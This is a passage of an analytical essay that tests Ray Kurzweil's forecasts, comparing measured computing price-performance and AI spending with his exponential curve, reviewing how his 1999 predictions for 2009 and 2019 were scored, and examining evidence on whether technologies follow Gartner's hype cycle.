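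| Source | Hardware | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, in AI Impacts | Computers | 1940–2001 | 1.6 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | 2000–2005 | 1.5 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | 2005–2015 | 3.4 years |
| AI Impacts | Cheapest hardware, 32-bit | 2011–2017 | 3 to 5 years |
| Epoch AI | GPUs, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 2.1 to 3.0 years |
| Epoch AI | AI chips sold, all precisions | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |
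| Kurzweil's formula | Best machine | 2005–2023 | 1.0 year |

The 1.7-year doubling time is not enough to show that growth is speeding up again. The newer measure counts gains from low-precision circuits, which the 32-bit series leave out, and its margin of error runs from 1.4 to 2.3 years. Price-performance nearly doubled in a year during the burst after mid-2024, but every measured average in the table is longer than the one year in Kurzweil's formula. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, average performance per dollar grew by a factor of 2.5, while Kurzweil's curve rises by a factor of about eight.

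### Does the long curve still bend upwards?

The LessWrong post defends the curve by arguing that recent studies cover too short a period. A 15-year series mostly describes GPUs, whose improvement should slow as they mature, as in any paradigm, while Kurzweil's chart also includes the jumps from one paradigm to the next. The post adds a 2023 gaming card, AMD's RX 7600, judges it to be on trend, and fits a curve by eye with a doubling time of 0.93 years. On that curve, computing would become roughly a thousand times cheaper by 2030, compared with ten times at the growth rates found in recent studies.

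The card is well below Kurzweil's trend. It does 21.4 trillion calculations per second for $270, or 7.9 × 10^13 for $1,000, and his formula gives about 140 times as much for 2023. That gap, about two powers of ten, is easy to miss on a chart that covers more than twenty. A commenter who used to design chips also found slowing growth in a list of cheap, fast machines. Price-performance took six years to rise a hundredfold from 1997, and the next two hundredfold rises took nine and eleven years.

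The figures in Kurzweil's 2024 book are more favorable to him. He writes that a dollar buys 1.6 trillion times as much computing as in 1959. Combined with his figure of an 11,200-fold increase since 2005, this gives a doubling time of about 20 months between 1959 and 2005 and 16 months between 2005 and 2023. Growth did speed up on his data, but his 2001 formula gives shorter doubling times of 18 months for the earlier period and 12 for the later one.

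Steve Jurvetson, a technology investor, has kept the chart up to date. In steve.blog's *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), he described it as a double exponential that had held for over a century. His latest version, also on steve.blog, covers 128 years and a 10^21-fold improvement, an average of one doubling every 22 months. Its last point is a prediction for 2026. He advises businesses to plan for another twenty years of the same growth.

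Both Kurzweil and Jurvetson plot only the best machine of each period. Jurvetson writes that thousands of other machines lie below the line, including everything Intel has made in the past 15 years. Plotting only the best machines is a sensible way to show what is possible, but it favours an upward bend. Suppose one kind of chip starts at 1 and doubles every two years, while another starts at ¼ and doubles every year. The best available chip improves from 1 to 4 in the first four years and from 4 to 64 in the next four, although neither kind has changed its pace. On a logarithmic chart, the upper edge of a set of straight lines can bend only upwards. The plotted curve can bend down only if the leading kind of chip slows before a successor overtakes it.

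The bend in such a chart is still real progress, and Kurzweil's argument is that people switch to better kinds of machine. But measuring by the best machine would not close the present shortfall, which is a factor of several hundred. At the end of 2025, the best chip in Epoch AI's comparison gave only about 2.6 times as much computing per dollar as the average purchase.

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested the shape of the curve statistically, also using only record-setting machines. The paper is the full version of the work in which they rejected constant exponential growth for all six of their data series. They could not establish what kind of faster growth had taken place. Two plain exponentials joined at a break did best overall and Kurzweil's double exponential came third, but the differences were very small.

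The choice between a double exponential and two exponentials joined at a break greatly affects forecasts, because curves that almost coincide over the past century diverge widely afterwards. Two joined exponentials would mean growth sped up once and then stayed at its new rate. Nordhaus had found such a break around the Second World War. The measurements since 2005 fit this pattern better than a double exponential, under which doubling times should have kept shrinking.

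### When $1,000 buys a brain

The date at which $1,000 buys the computing power of a brain also depends on how much computing a brain does. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy that compares several ways of estimating this. One adds up the calculations needed to model what neurons and their connections do. Another starts with a part of the brain that software can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up. A third uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit.

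Carlsmith considers estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 calculations per second plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough to perform the brain's tasks, and gives less than a 10% chance that they require more than 10^21. The last column of the following table starts from the GB300's 1.8 × 10^14 at the end of 2025 and assumes that price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years.

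| Calculations per second for one brain | Date on Kurzweil's curve | Date at the measured pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2013 | by 2020 |
| 10^15 | 2019 | 2030 |
| 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil, 2001) | 2023 | 2037 |
| 10^17 | 2025 | 2041 |

The first date in the last column comes from a real chip, Nvidia's V100, which Carlsmith says did about 10^14 calculations per second and cost about $10,000 in 2020.

Kurzweil argued that errors in the brain estimate hardly matter, because exponential growth soon makes up for them. This is less true when growth is slower. If the brain needs 10^17 rather than 10^15, the date is six years later on his curve and eleven years later at the measured pace. In his 2005 appendix, Kurzweil allowed that simulating every neuron in detail might take 10^19, which would put the date at 2031 on his curve and about 2053 at the measured pace. If Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10^15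 is right, however, $1,000 will buy a brain's worth of computing around 2030, because Kurzweil's overestimates of hardware growth and of the brain's needs would roughly cancel out.

Besides doing enough calculations per second, a computer needs enough memory and must move data fast enough. Carlsmith assumes that it meets both of these needs, but notes that they are often the bottleneck. One researcher who simulated a brain would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its connections. He didn't have that much memory, so his program recomputed the brain's wiring at every step.

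Training a neural network also takes far more computing than using it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an image-recognition network takes about 10^10 calculations to classify a picture but took 10^19 to train. A machine with the computing power of a brain could therefore run a human-level program that it would be too slow to train in a reasonable time.

### Price-performance or total computing power?

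The first human-level machine could cost billions of dollars, so a company could build one before $1,000 buys as much computing power as a human brain has. Kurzweil's date of 2029 depends on whether somebody can afford enough computing to train and run such a system, and for that the total amount of computing matters more than its price.

The total computing used to train leading language models has grown much faster than price-performance. Epoch AI estimates on its trends page that it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Kurzweil's curve rises only about a hundredfold between 2020 and 2026. Companies achieved the faster growth by using more chips and training for longer, as well as by buying better chips, and the cost of training grew 3.5-fold a year.

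The same is true of the hardware as a whole. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold. Epoch AI also reports that the record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Most of this growth came from spending. In the sales that Epoch AI tracks, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, roughly sixteenfold after inflation. Performance per dollar rose only 2.5-fold over the same period. Kurzweil's price projection therefore failed, but AI developers still got the computing he thought they would need by 2029 because they paid more for it than he expected.

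The 2045 date is harder to defend in this way. In the calculation that AI Impacts reconstructed, the world spends about $1 trillion a year on computing by the early 2030s and adds at least 10^26 calculations per second every year. The AI chips sold in 2025 cost about $200 billion and added roughly 3 × 10^22 calculations per second, counting 8-bit calculations. If the amount added each year kept growing 2.5 times a year, it would reach 10^26 around 2034, only slightly late. But with price-performance doubling every 1.7 years, buyers would have to spend about $18 trillion that year, more than half of US GDP. If spending levelled off at Kurzweil's $1 trillion, the amount added each year would reach 10^26 around 2041.

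Kurzweil's calculation for the Singularity requires $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s. At the measured pace, it would buy about 4 × 10^17 in 2045, some 200 million times less, and would reach 10^26 only around 2090. More spending cannot plausibly close that gap, so this version of the 2045 date depends on a new kind of hardware that improves much faster than today's chips. But Kurzweil never showed that a Singularity requires this much computing, so missing the target would refute his calculation without ruling out the drastic change he expects by 2045.

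## How the 1999 forecasts for 2009 and 2019 turned out

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil forecast how fast computers would improve and what people would do with them. One chapter describes 2009 and another 2019, both in the present tense, covering subjects from schools and offices to war and medicine. These chapters are a good test of whether he can use hardware trends to predict when their effects will arrive. Kurzweil judged 86% of his 2009 predictions correct, whereas two groups of volunteers judged 42% and 30% correct. A third group judged about 24% of his 2019 predictions correct.

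### What he predicted

The following twelve statements show the range of his forecasts:

| Year | Statement | Verdict for that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | People "primarily use portable computers" | True. Laptops had just overtaken desktops in sales |
| 2009 | Dictation software produces "the majority of text" | False. Nearly everyone typed |
| 2009 | Translating telephones are "commonly used for many language pairs" | False. The first phone apps had only just appeared |
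| 2009 | Students have computers "weighing under a pound" and use them mainly by voice and pointing | False |
| 2009 | The decade has brought "continuous economic expansion and prosperity" | False. It ended in a financial crisis |
| 2009 | Privacy is "a primary political issue" | Mostly true |
| 2019 | Software translates speech well "for most common language pairs" | Mostly true |
| 2019 | Virtual touch is "widely available and fully convincing" | False |
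| 2019 | Most workers spend "the majority of their time acquiring new skills" | False |
| 2019 | People widely use watches and clothes that diagnose illness | Partly true. Smartwatches were common but detected few conditions |
| 2019 | The expected life span is "over one hundred" | False. It was about 79 in the United States |
| 2019 | Databases record "practically every move" a person makes | Mostly true |

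Several of the false predictions describe technology that existed in some form by the forecast date. Dictation programs worked in 2009, for example, but few people wrote with them. Kurzweil usually predicted that a technology would be common, and whether it becomes common depends on prices, habits and institutions as well as on what engineers can build.

His hardware forecast for 2009 was much better. He expected a $1,000 personal computer to do about a trillion calculations per second, and one with a good graphics card could. He was right about the hardware but too early about its uses, as Amara's law would predict. He began the 2009 chapter with a version of that law, but argued that change had become so fast that ten years already counted as the long term.

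### How Kurzweil scored himself

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of the forecasts for 2009 that seemed wrong to him. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 and that 102 of them were right. He counted 89 as entirely correct and 13 as "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. In October he published a detailed analysis. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, divided the same forecasts into 147 statements:

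| Kurzweil's verdict | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 115 | 78% |
| Essentially correct | 12 | 8% |
| Partially correct | 17 | 12% |
| Wrong | 3 | 2% |

The first two rows add up to his 86%. The January count was 94%, so his score for the same book and year fell eight points in nine months.

Kurzweil defended the "essentially correct" category with a scene from a film he was making. He had bet $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and in the film one does so in 2033. He would lose the bet, but he asked whose vision of the future would have been right, since his opponents thought a machine would take centuries to pass, if one ever did. That is a fair point about the bet, but the category adds only eight percentage points to his score, so most of his disagreement with other assessors must come from the statements he called entirely correct.

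Kurzweil interpreted many of his predictions generously when he graded them. He had predicted that people would commonly have computers in their clothing and jewellery, and his evidence included music players clipped to sleeves and a jacket with many hidden pockets for gadgets. Largely because of electronic trading on financial markets, he marked as correct his prediction that "at least half of all transactions" would take place online. He also marked as correct his prediction that computers would reliably recognise their owners' faces, although his evidence was that some laptops offered the feature.

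He also marked his forecast of "continuous economic expansion" as correct, because he had qualified it with "despite occasional corrections" and American output had fallen in only one year. His table, however, shows output per person falling in both 2008 and 2009.

Kurzweil treated forecasts that were running late in a similar way. He had expected supercomputers to reach 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, in 2009. The IBM machine he cited as already running did a little over one million billion. He called the forecast essentially correct because IBM was building a machine twenty times faster, which it planned to switch on in 2012.

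John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, criticised this way of scoring in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). He noticed that Kurzweil accused critics of reading him too literally but relied on exact wording to defend himself. For instance, Kurzweil defended his prediction that displays in eyeglasses would be in use by saying he had never called them common. But he had called three-dimensional chips common, and he marked that prediction correct too. Rennie cited a market survey's forecast that such chips would have only about 6% of the non-memory market by 2015.

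Rennie also argued that a loose enough reading makes a forecast empty. Kurzweil told an audience in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010. If he meant only that small devices would take over some of their work, this had already happened, because the BlackBerry smartphone came out in 2002.

Rennie was too harsh about Kurzweil's best-known success, the 1990 forecast that portable computers would connect people to worldwide networks of information. He pointed out that the French were already using almost three million terminals in 1987 to look up telephone numbers and chat with strangers. But he also quoted an American newspaper article from that year which called the vision of an electronic society illusory. The idea wasn't new, but people still disagreed about whether it would catch on in America, and Kurzweil correctly predicted that it would.

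### Armstrong's two studies

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted a more independent score. He first judged ten randomly chosen statements for 2009 himself and found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. He then recruited volunteers and reported the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013).

Armstrong divided the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. One volunteer rated all 172. Overall, 42% of their ratings were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. Giving each volunteer equal weight, however many statements they rated, made very little difference. In a second group, recruited through a website where volunteers earned points, 30% of the ratings were true or weakly true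 and 57% were false or weakly false.

Armstrong considered Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. The evidence for the second claim is stronger. The two groups' scores differed by twelve points, which shows how much the result depends on the assessor, but even the more generous group gave Kurzweil less than half the score he gave himself.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements for 2019. His instructions, in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, told assessors to ignore the effects of the pandemic, which had just begun. They were also to ignore how trivial a statement was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would have counted as true. Thirty-four people returned 3,078 ratings, and 24 of them rated every statement. The results were considerably worse:

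| Rating | Share for 2019 |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 50% |

On a scale from 1 for true to 5 for false, the best statement, with an average of 1.3, was that the existence of a human underclass "continues as an issue". Armstrong thought this less trivial than it looks, because many people in 1999 expected great social improvements. The second-best, with 1.4, was the more impressive prediction that people would protect themselves with nearly unbreakable encryption, but that privacy would remain a major issue because databases would record almost everything they did.

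Five statements, all about virtual reality, were simply false according to every assessor who rated them. Kurzweil predicted that telephone calls would include three-dimensional images, projected through glasses or contact lenses, that could fool people into thinking the caller was in the room. He also predicted booths that would simulate touch so well that people would use them for medical examinations and sex, often even when their partner was nearby.

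Assessors were most often undecided about the statement that scientists now fully recognise the brain's many specialised regions. Scientists had recognised these regions long before 1999, so the statement was hardly a forecast. Assessors disagreed most about whether a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue", probably because they had different students in mind.

### Was he right but ten years early?

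Some of Kurzweil's defenders argue that he was right about what would happen but expected it about ten years too soon. One forecast he marked as wrong fits this argument closely. He predicted, partly as a joke about Microsoft, that a company in the north-western United States would be worth a trillion dollars by 2009, and Microsoft reached that value in April 2019.

Kurzweil also marked as wrong his forecast that drivers would sit back on long journeys while sensors in the highway guided their cars. In 2010 he judged this to be "about ten years off". Sixteen years later, such highways are still not in general use. Carmakers put the sensors in the car instead, and most of their systems still require the driver to pay attention.

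For the 2019 chapter, seven of the ten extra years have passed. These six statements were false or mostly false in 2019:

| Statement for 2019 | In 2026 |
|---|---|
| People communicate with computers as they would with a human assistant | Largely true, though they still type a great deal |
| Neural networks and genetic algorithms do most of the world's computing | Probably true of neural networks, false of genetic algorithms |
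| Simulated teachers provide most learning | False, though many students use chatbots |
| Reliable household robots do cleaning and other chores everywhere | False. Few homes have a robot that does more than clean floors or mow lawns |
| Nearly all roads have automated driving systems | False. Driverless taxis work in some cities |
| The expected life span is over one hundred | False. It is about 79 in the United States |

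The two statements that have largely come true are about software. The others also depend on reliable machines in the physical world, changes in schools or advances in medicine. For the last statement to be only ten years late, life expectancy would have to rise by more than twenty years before the end of 2029.

In 2020, a commenter on Armstrong's first study saw the same pattern. He thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software, including speech recognition and neural networks. He also thought nobody in 1999 could have predicted the progress in speech recognition just by extrapolating from the methods then in use.

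This pattern supports Kurzweil's 2029 date more than his 2045 date. A machine that can hold a human conversation is mainly a software achievement, but his Singularity now depends on nanotechnology, which belongs with the physical and medical forecasts, where he did worst.

The delay could also be either a fixed number of years or a multiple of the time Kurzweil predicted. If everything arrives ten years after his date, his forecasts for 2029 will come true in 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he thought, they will come true in 2059, sixty years after 1999 instead of thirty. The forecasts for 2009 can't show which is right, because they would come true in 2019 either way.

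Rescoring the forecasts later has another drawback. As Armstrong pointed out, most of Kurzweil's statements describe changes that people are unlikely to reverse, so his score should rise over time even if he has no skill at dating them. Statements can also come true for unrelated reasons. In 2020, most meetings and much teaching moved online because of a pandemic rather than better technology, and most teaching later moved back to classrooms.

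### What a fair score requires

Armstrong considered even a score of 30% far better than chance, because nearly all detailed statements picked at random from everything that might happen would be false. A score of 50% is therefore more impressive for Kurzweil's forecasts than it would be for coin tosses, which have only two equally likely outcomes. But chance is a very low standard, since any sensible person can do better than random statements. A comparison with other well-informed people in 1999 would be more useful.

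The difficulty of each statement matters too. Armstrong's volunteers rated "intelligent roads are in use" separately from the remark that local roads were still mostly conventional. One volunteer judged the first statement false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil half marks for the pair, although the bold prediction was wrong and the correct statement only qualified it.

Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions, and informed people would have given five of them a 90% chance and the other five a 10% chance. They would expect five of the ten to come true, so if five do, the forecaster scores 50% without having shown any special foresight. Suppose another forecaster makes ten predictions that each seemed to have a 10% chance, and three come true. That score is only 30%, but it is three times what informed people expected.

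Nobody recorded what informed people in 1999 thought of Kurzweil's forecasts, and their views are hard to reconstruct now that the outcome is known. One commenter on Armstrong's study had read the book at school when it came out and had noted in the margins which forecasts he agreed with. A few hundred such copies would make an excellent baseline, though an imperfect one because, as another commenter replied, agreeing with a forecast is easier than thinking of it.

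Many of the statements also depend on the same idea, so they tend to be right or wrong together. The five unanimous failures for 2019 all depended on convincing virtual reality, which makes them closer to one mistake than to five. If the 105 statements were independent, the usual margin of error on a score of 24% would be about 8 percentage points. If each idea accounted for five statements, the 105 statements would reflect only 21 ideas, and the margin would be about 18 points.

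The measured accuracy also depends heavily on how an assessor divides the text. Suppose half of all sentences are true, each passage contains three, and the truth of each sentence is independent of the others. Two readers who agree on which sentences are true would still report different results. A reader who judges single sentences would report 50%, while one who counts a passage as true only if all three sentences are true would report 12.5%.

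Even with a fixed division, the wording can make a prediction hard to judge. Kurzweil predicted that cables would be disappearing because parts such as microphones would use short-range wireless. In *Kurzweil's predictions*, a discussion of Armstrong's first ten verdicts, a commenter argued that the microphone inside a mobile phone should not count either way, since no user would see a cable there. Mobile phones contain so many of the world's microphones that excluding them could change the verdict.

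Forecasters can prevent some of these disputes by deciding in advance how they will keep score. In 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated forecasts, some for events that would happen by a certain year and others for events that would not happen before a certain year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) used different colours to mark whether he had been exactly right, too pessimistic or too optimistic. By these rules, nearly all of Kurzweil's mistakes would be marked as too optimistic. A simple percentage of correct forecasts doesn't show the direction of his errors, which anyone who wants to correct his later dates needs to know.

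Other futurists' records vary just as much depending on how they are scored. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, published a review of forecasts by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, which a research firm had scored at his request. Among the forecasts with a clear outcome, Asimov and Clarke were right a little under half the time and Heinlein about a third of the time. Karnofsky concluded that the record of futurists seemed fine.

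A few months later the programmer Dan Luu reviewed a different group, including Kurzweil, which he took mostly from a list of well-known futurists. Most of those he could score were right no more than about a tenth of the time. Luu also thought the scoring in Karnofsky's review was too lenient. He found that the better forecasters knew their subject in detail and studied their own past mistakes.

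Kurzweil's results from Armstrong's volunteers are similar to those of the science-fiction writers, but his result from Luu is among the poor ones. Because the reviewers used different standards, these figures cannot show whether he is better or worse than other futurists. The reviewers agree, however, that the 86% he gave himself is far too high.

### Do forecasters expect to live to see it?

Kurzweil will turn 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. Many critics suspect that people who predict a technological paradise choose a date that lets them enjoy it. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Pattie Maes noticed that colleagues who hoped to transfer their minds to computers tended to expect to do so around age seventy. The writer Kevin Kelly later named this the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed something similar.

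Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the claim in 2012 with 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They compared each predicted date with the forecaster's estimated life expectancy. If the claim were true, many of the dates should have fallen near the end of the forecaster's life. Only twelve, or 13%, fell within five years of it, and the rest were widely scattered. The pattern may still hold for people who hope for immortality, a much smaller group than people who forecast AI.

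More than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, regardless of when they were writing. Such a date is close enough to be exciting but usually too far away to embarrass the forecaster soon. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, so expertise was not a good reason to trust a date. Current predictions also closely resembled those that had already failed.

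Kurzweil is a partial exception. In 1999 he made a forecast for 2029, thirty years ahead. He did not postpone it, and when he repeated it in 2024, five years remained.

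## Do technologies follow the hype cycle?

By the best available count, only about a fifth of new technologies go through the whole hype cycle. Many others catch on without a crash, and most that crash never recover. These figures are rough because they rely on Gartner's own charts, and the studies that use outside data cover very few technologies.

### What a test needs

To test the curve, researchers need a measure of expectations, a measure of maturity, and a definition of peaks and troughs that they choose before looking at the data. They can estimate expectations from news articles, web searches or investment, and maturity from sales, performance or the share of intended users who have adopted the technology.

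All the measures of expectations are imperfect. News coverage increases during scandals as well as crazes, and people search online for things they distrust. Investment also depends on interest rates.

Whether a technology fits the hype cycle can depend on the definition of a trough. Suppose newspapers print 10 articles about a technology in its first year, followed by 40, 100, 70, 45, 60 and 80 in the next six. The technology had a trough in its fifth year if a trough means a fall of at least half from the peak, but it had none if a trough means a fall of at least two thirds. Researchers who choose the definition after seeing the numbers can therefore choose whether the technology fits the curve.

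A test also has to run long enough. Gartner allows slow technologies one or two decades to reach the plateau, so a technology that has spent five years in the trough may be failing or just slow.

### Tests against news and searches

In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) combined Gartner's charts for energy companies and utilities from 2003 to 2009 and examined how Gartner had treated the 46 technologies on them. They then tested three more closely: tidal power, solar panels, and power plants that turn coal into gas before burning it. For each, they counted news articles and search requests and compared the results with Gartner's method. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize" the method and suggested that Gartner adopt a mathematical model to calculate a technology's position on the hype cycle.

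This is better evidence against Gartner's method than against the curve itself. Seven years is too short to follow most energy technologies from first excitement to widespread use, and three cases are too few to show how common a pattern is. The news and search counts measured only attention, so they could not show whether a technology was maturing while people ignored it.

In 2016 Martin Steinert returned to the subject with Ozgur Dedehayir. They reviewed the research on the hype cycle, looked for the curve in Gartner's records, and found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports. They proposed that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of how technologies develop, without assuming that Gartner's whole sequence will occur. Their paper covers more literature than the earlier one but uses the same 46 technologies and three cases, so it is not a second independent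 test.

### Counting the technologies on Gartner's charts

In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed every Gartner chart of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016, having found no useful retrospective. Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes his conclusion that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle". Of more than 200 technologies, over 50 appeared in only one year. Mullany found only a handful that Gartner had noticed early and that then moved fairly predictably through the whole cycle.

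The Economist extended his work in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024). It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten do not recover. Its examples of technologies that have not recovered include carbon nanotubes, which Kurzweil favoured for his three-dimensional circuits. Nanotubes were already on Gartner's 2005 chart, according to Out-Law News' *Hyped technologies for 2005* (2005).

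If a fifth of technologies complete the cycle, and four in ten of those in the trough recover, about half of all technologies must enter the trough. Combined with Raskino's estimate that about 40% of innovations reach the plateau, these figures imply the following for 100 technologies:

| | Succeed | Do not succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the trough | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Never enter the trough | 20 | 30 | 50 |
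| All | 40 | 60 | 100 |

On these numbers, a technology that enters the trough is exactly as likely to succeed as one that never does. The exact match is partly luck, because the estimates are rough and come from different samples. But if they are even approximately right, a crash is hardly any evidence about whether a technology will succeed. Neither Kurzweil nor his critics could then treat AI's past busts as a sign of whether it will bring a revolution or fail.

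Few of the technologies on the charts complete the cycle, even though Gartner's selection should, if anything, favour the curve. Fenn explained in About Digital Dictation's *Gartner* (2010) that Gartner picks technologies with particularly high levels of hype, as well as less noticed ones that it expects to matter. A sample chosen partly for hype should contain many peaks.

The counts still depend heavily on judgment. The Economist describes cloud computing as rising in a fairly straight line, without euphoria or a bust, but Mullany had included it among the few technologies that followed the cycle. In WHYY's *Believe the hype*, a report on the 2014 chart, the Gartner analyst Hung LeHong said there was negative hype about it at the time. People may well have complained about cloud computing while companies bought more of it every year, so the verdict depends on whether one measures opinion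 or use.

Counting every name that disappears from the charts as a failure probably overstates the number of failures. BigDATAwire's *‘Smart Machines’ Top the Hype Cycle, Gartner Says* (2016) reports that Gartner had dropped "big data" the year before, apparently because it was everywhere, and had renamed "Smart Advisors" to "Cognitive Expert Advisers". In Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2023* (2023), analysts removed natural language processing because they had split it into several technologies, and deep learning because it belonged on a more specialised chart, though neither had failed. Successes can also appear on the charts late. Gerard points out that smartphones first appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006, apparently without ever having been at the peak.

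Some technologies that look like failures may need more time. Raskino told The Irish Times that customer relationship management software took about 20 years to become normal in business. A review of 17 years of charts would not have covered that whole period.

### Speech recognition, software agents and machine learning

Speech recognition has one of the longest records of any AI technology on Gartner's charts:

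| Year | Gartner's view of speech recognition |
|---|---|
| 1995 | Nearly mature |
| 2003 | On the slope in call centres, in the trough on desktop computers |
| 2010 | On the slope |
| 2014 | At or close to the plateau |
| 2018 | Up to two years from the plateau, on a chart for the digital workplace |

Mullany used speech recognition's 1995 position to show how people can think a technology is almost finished when it will take decades longer. Accounts of its position in 2014 differ slightly. WHYY reported that it was the only technology on the plateau, while New Electronics' *20 years of the Hype Cycle* (2014) described it as approaching the plateau, with mainstream adoption less than two years away. Gartner (2018) observed that people were using speech recognition every day, but still placed it short of the plateau on its workplace chart.

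The order of these positions roughly fits the second half of the curve, but the timing was little help to anyone planning a product. The name also covers very different technologies. WHYY interviewed Eliot Spindel, a programmer who is quadriplegic and dictates his code. He had to pause after every word with 1990s programs, but by 2014 he could speak in whole phrases. Developers had also begun to replace older statistical methods with neural networks, so part of the climb came from a different technology.

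Related technologies were at different stages in 2014. New Electronics reported that Gartner placed natural-language question answering at the peak and speech-to-speech translation at the trigger, at least five years from the market. Kurzweil had expected translating telephones to be common in 2009.

Software agents have had several peaks, whereas Gartner's curve has one. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen describe how agents returned after the disappointment of the 1990s, with web services and again with the current AI assistants. In their 2003 guide, Linden and Fenn counted agents among the "phoenix" technologies, which usually develop very slowly because of basic problems of method. They added that outside events can renew interest in such technologies, as terrorist attacks could for biometrics. The history of agents fits the curve if each revival starts a new cycle, but then nobody can tell from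 a recovery whether it will last or lead to another trough.

Linden and Fenn also wrote that some AI technologies hyped in the 1980s, including expert systems and genetic algorithms, had been reduced to niche uses but might re-emerge. AI did come back on a much larger scale, mainly through neural networks, which were not among their examples. Someone who expected AI to recover because of the guide would have been right, but could easily have invested in the wrong AI technologies.

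Machine learning fits the curve worst, because it moved backwards between 2015 and 2016, and technologies are supposed to move along the curve in only one direction. It was decades old when it first appeared on Gartner's main chart in 2015, already just past the peak. Gartner (2015) recommended it to companies that wanted more sophisticated ways to reach consumers. *Machine learning, blockchain reaching peak hype* (Bushell-Embling, 2016) reported that it was at the peak the following year, and a Gartner research director told Fortune (2016) the same.

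Machine learning's position on the hype cycle also depended on the country. On a chart for India, Gartner (2018) moved it from the trigger in 2017 to near the peak in 2018, two years after it reached the peak on the main chart. Companies in different countries can discover a technology at different times, but Linden and Fenn wrote in 2003 that machine learning had merged with statistics in the 1990s to become data mining, so businesses were using it long before its supposed trigger. The charts seem to record when Gartner's clients became excited about the name "machine learning".

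### If the curve is only a warning about timing

Gartner's defenders can answer that the curve was never meant as a law of nature, since Linden and Fenn call it an educational tool. Their main advice is that companies should neither buy a technology because it is fashionable nor ignore it because it is not. They recommend other methods for ranking technologies against each other. Even if most technologies skip part of the cycle, it is useful for a manager to know that publicity tends to come before working products.

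This defence leaves the curve predicting very little, because Gartner's exceptions already cover almost every other path. Virtual reality, for example, was already on its way to the trough on the first chart, in 1995, according to Marketoonist. In 2014, Gartner placed it at the bottom of the trough, at least five years from broad acceptance. New Electronics said this illustrated the hype cycle "quite nicely", although virtual reality had still not recovered after 19 years.

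Fenn has made a stronger claim than the modest defence. According to NZ Herald, she is convinced that the cycle is more or less predictable. Hot Air's *The never ending technology hype cycle* (2014) reports her view that a technology usually survives if it "truly holds promise". This may be true, but it is useful only if people can recognise the promise while the technology is still in the trough. If they judge a technology's promise by whether it survived, the claim is circular.

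Outsiders can check one kind of Gartner forecast, its estimates of how long technologies will take to mature. In Gartner (2008), Fenn predicted that Web 2.0 (websites whose users supply the content) would leave the trough within two years and have a transformational impact. Facebook passed 500 million users in 2010, so she was right in substance, though according to The Economist, the use of social media had simply kept rising. Gartner's failures include tablets, which, according to WHYY, caught on much sooner than it had predicted. A proper test would compare all of Gartner's estimates with a simple rule, such as assuming that every technology takes the same number of years to mature.

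The advice to look for bargains in the trough is also testable. Suppose an investor puts $1 into each of ten technologies in the trough and four recover, as The Economist's estimate suggests. If the other six return nothing, the four must return an average of more than $2.50 each for the investor to profit. Some recoveries pay far more than that, but the curve alone is no reason to expect it.

### Why people remember the recoveries

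Mullany suggests that the cycle seems more common than it is because people remember it selectively. They are surrounded by technologies that succeeded and forget most of those that failed. They also unconsciously remember their past predictions as better than they were. Forgetting the failures creates survivorship bias, because anyone who looks back at the difficult periods of today's successful technologies will find only those that ended well. In the table above, only 20 of the 50 technologies that entered the trough recovered, but a count limited to successful technologies would show all 20 recovering.

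The standard drawing of the curve has the same flaw. Its single line looks like the path of a typical technology, but only the technologies that survive the trough reach the right side. An accurate drawing would fork at the trough, with the thicker branch showing the majority that never recover.

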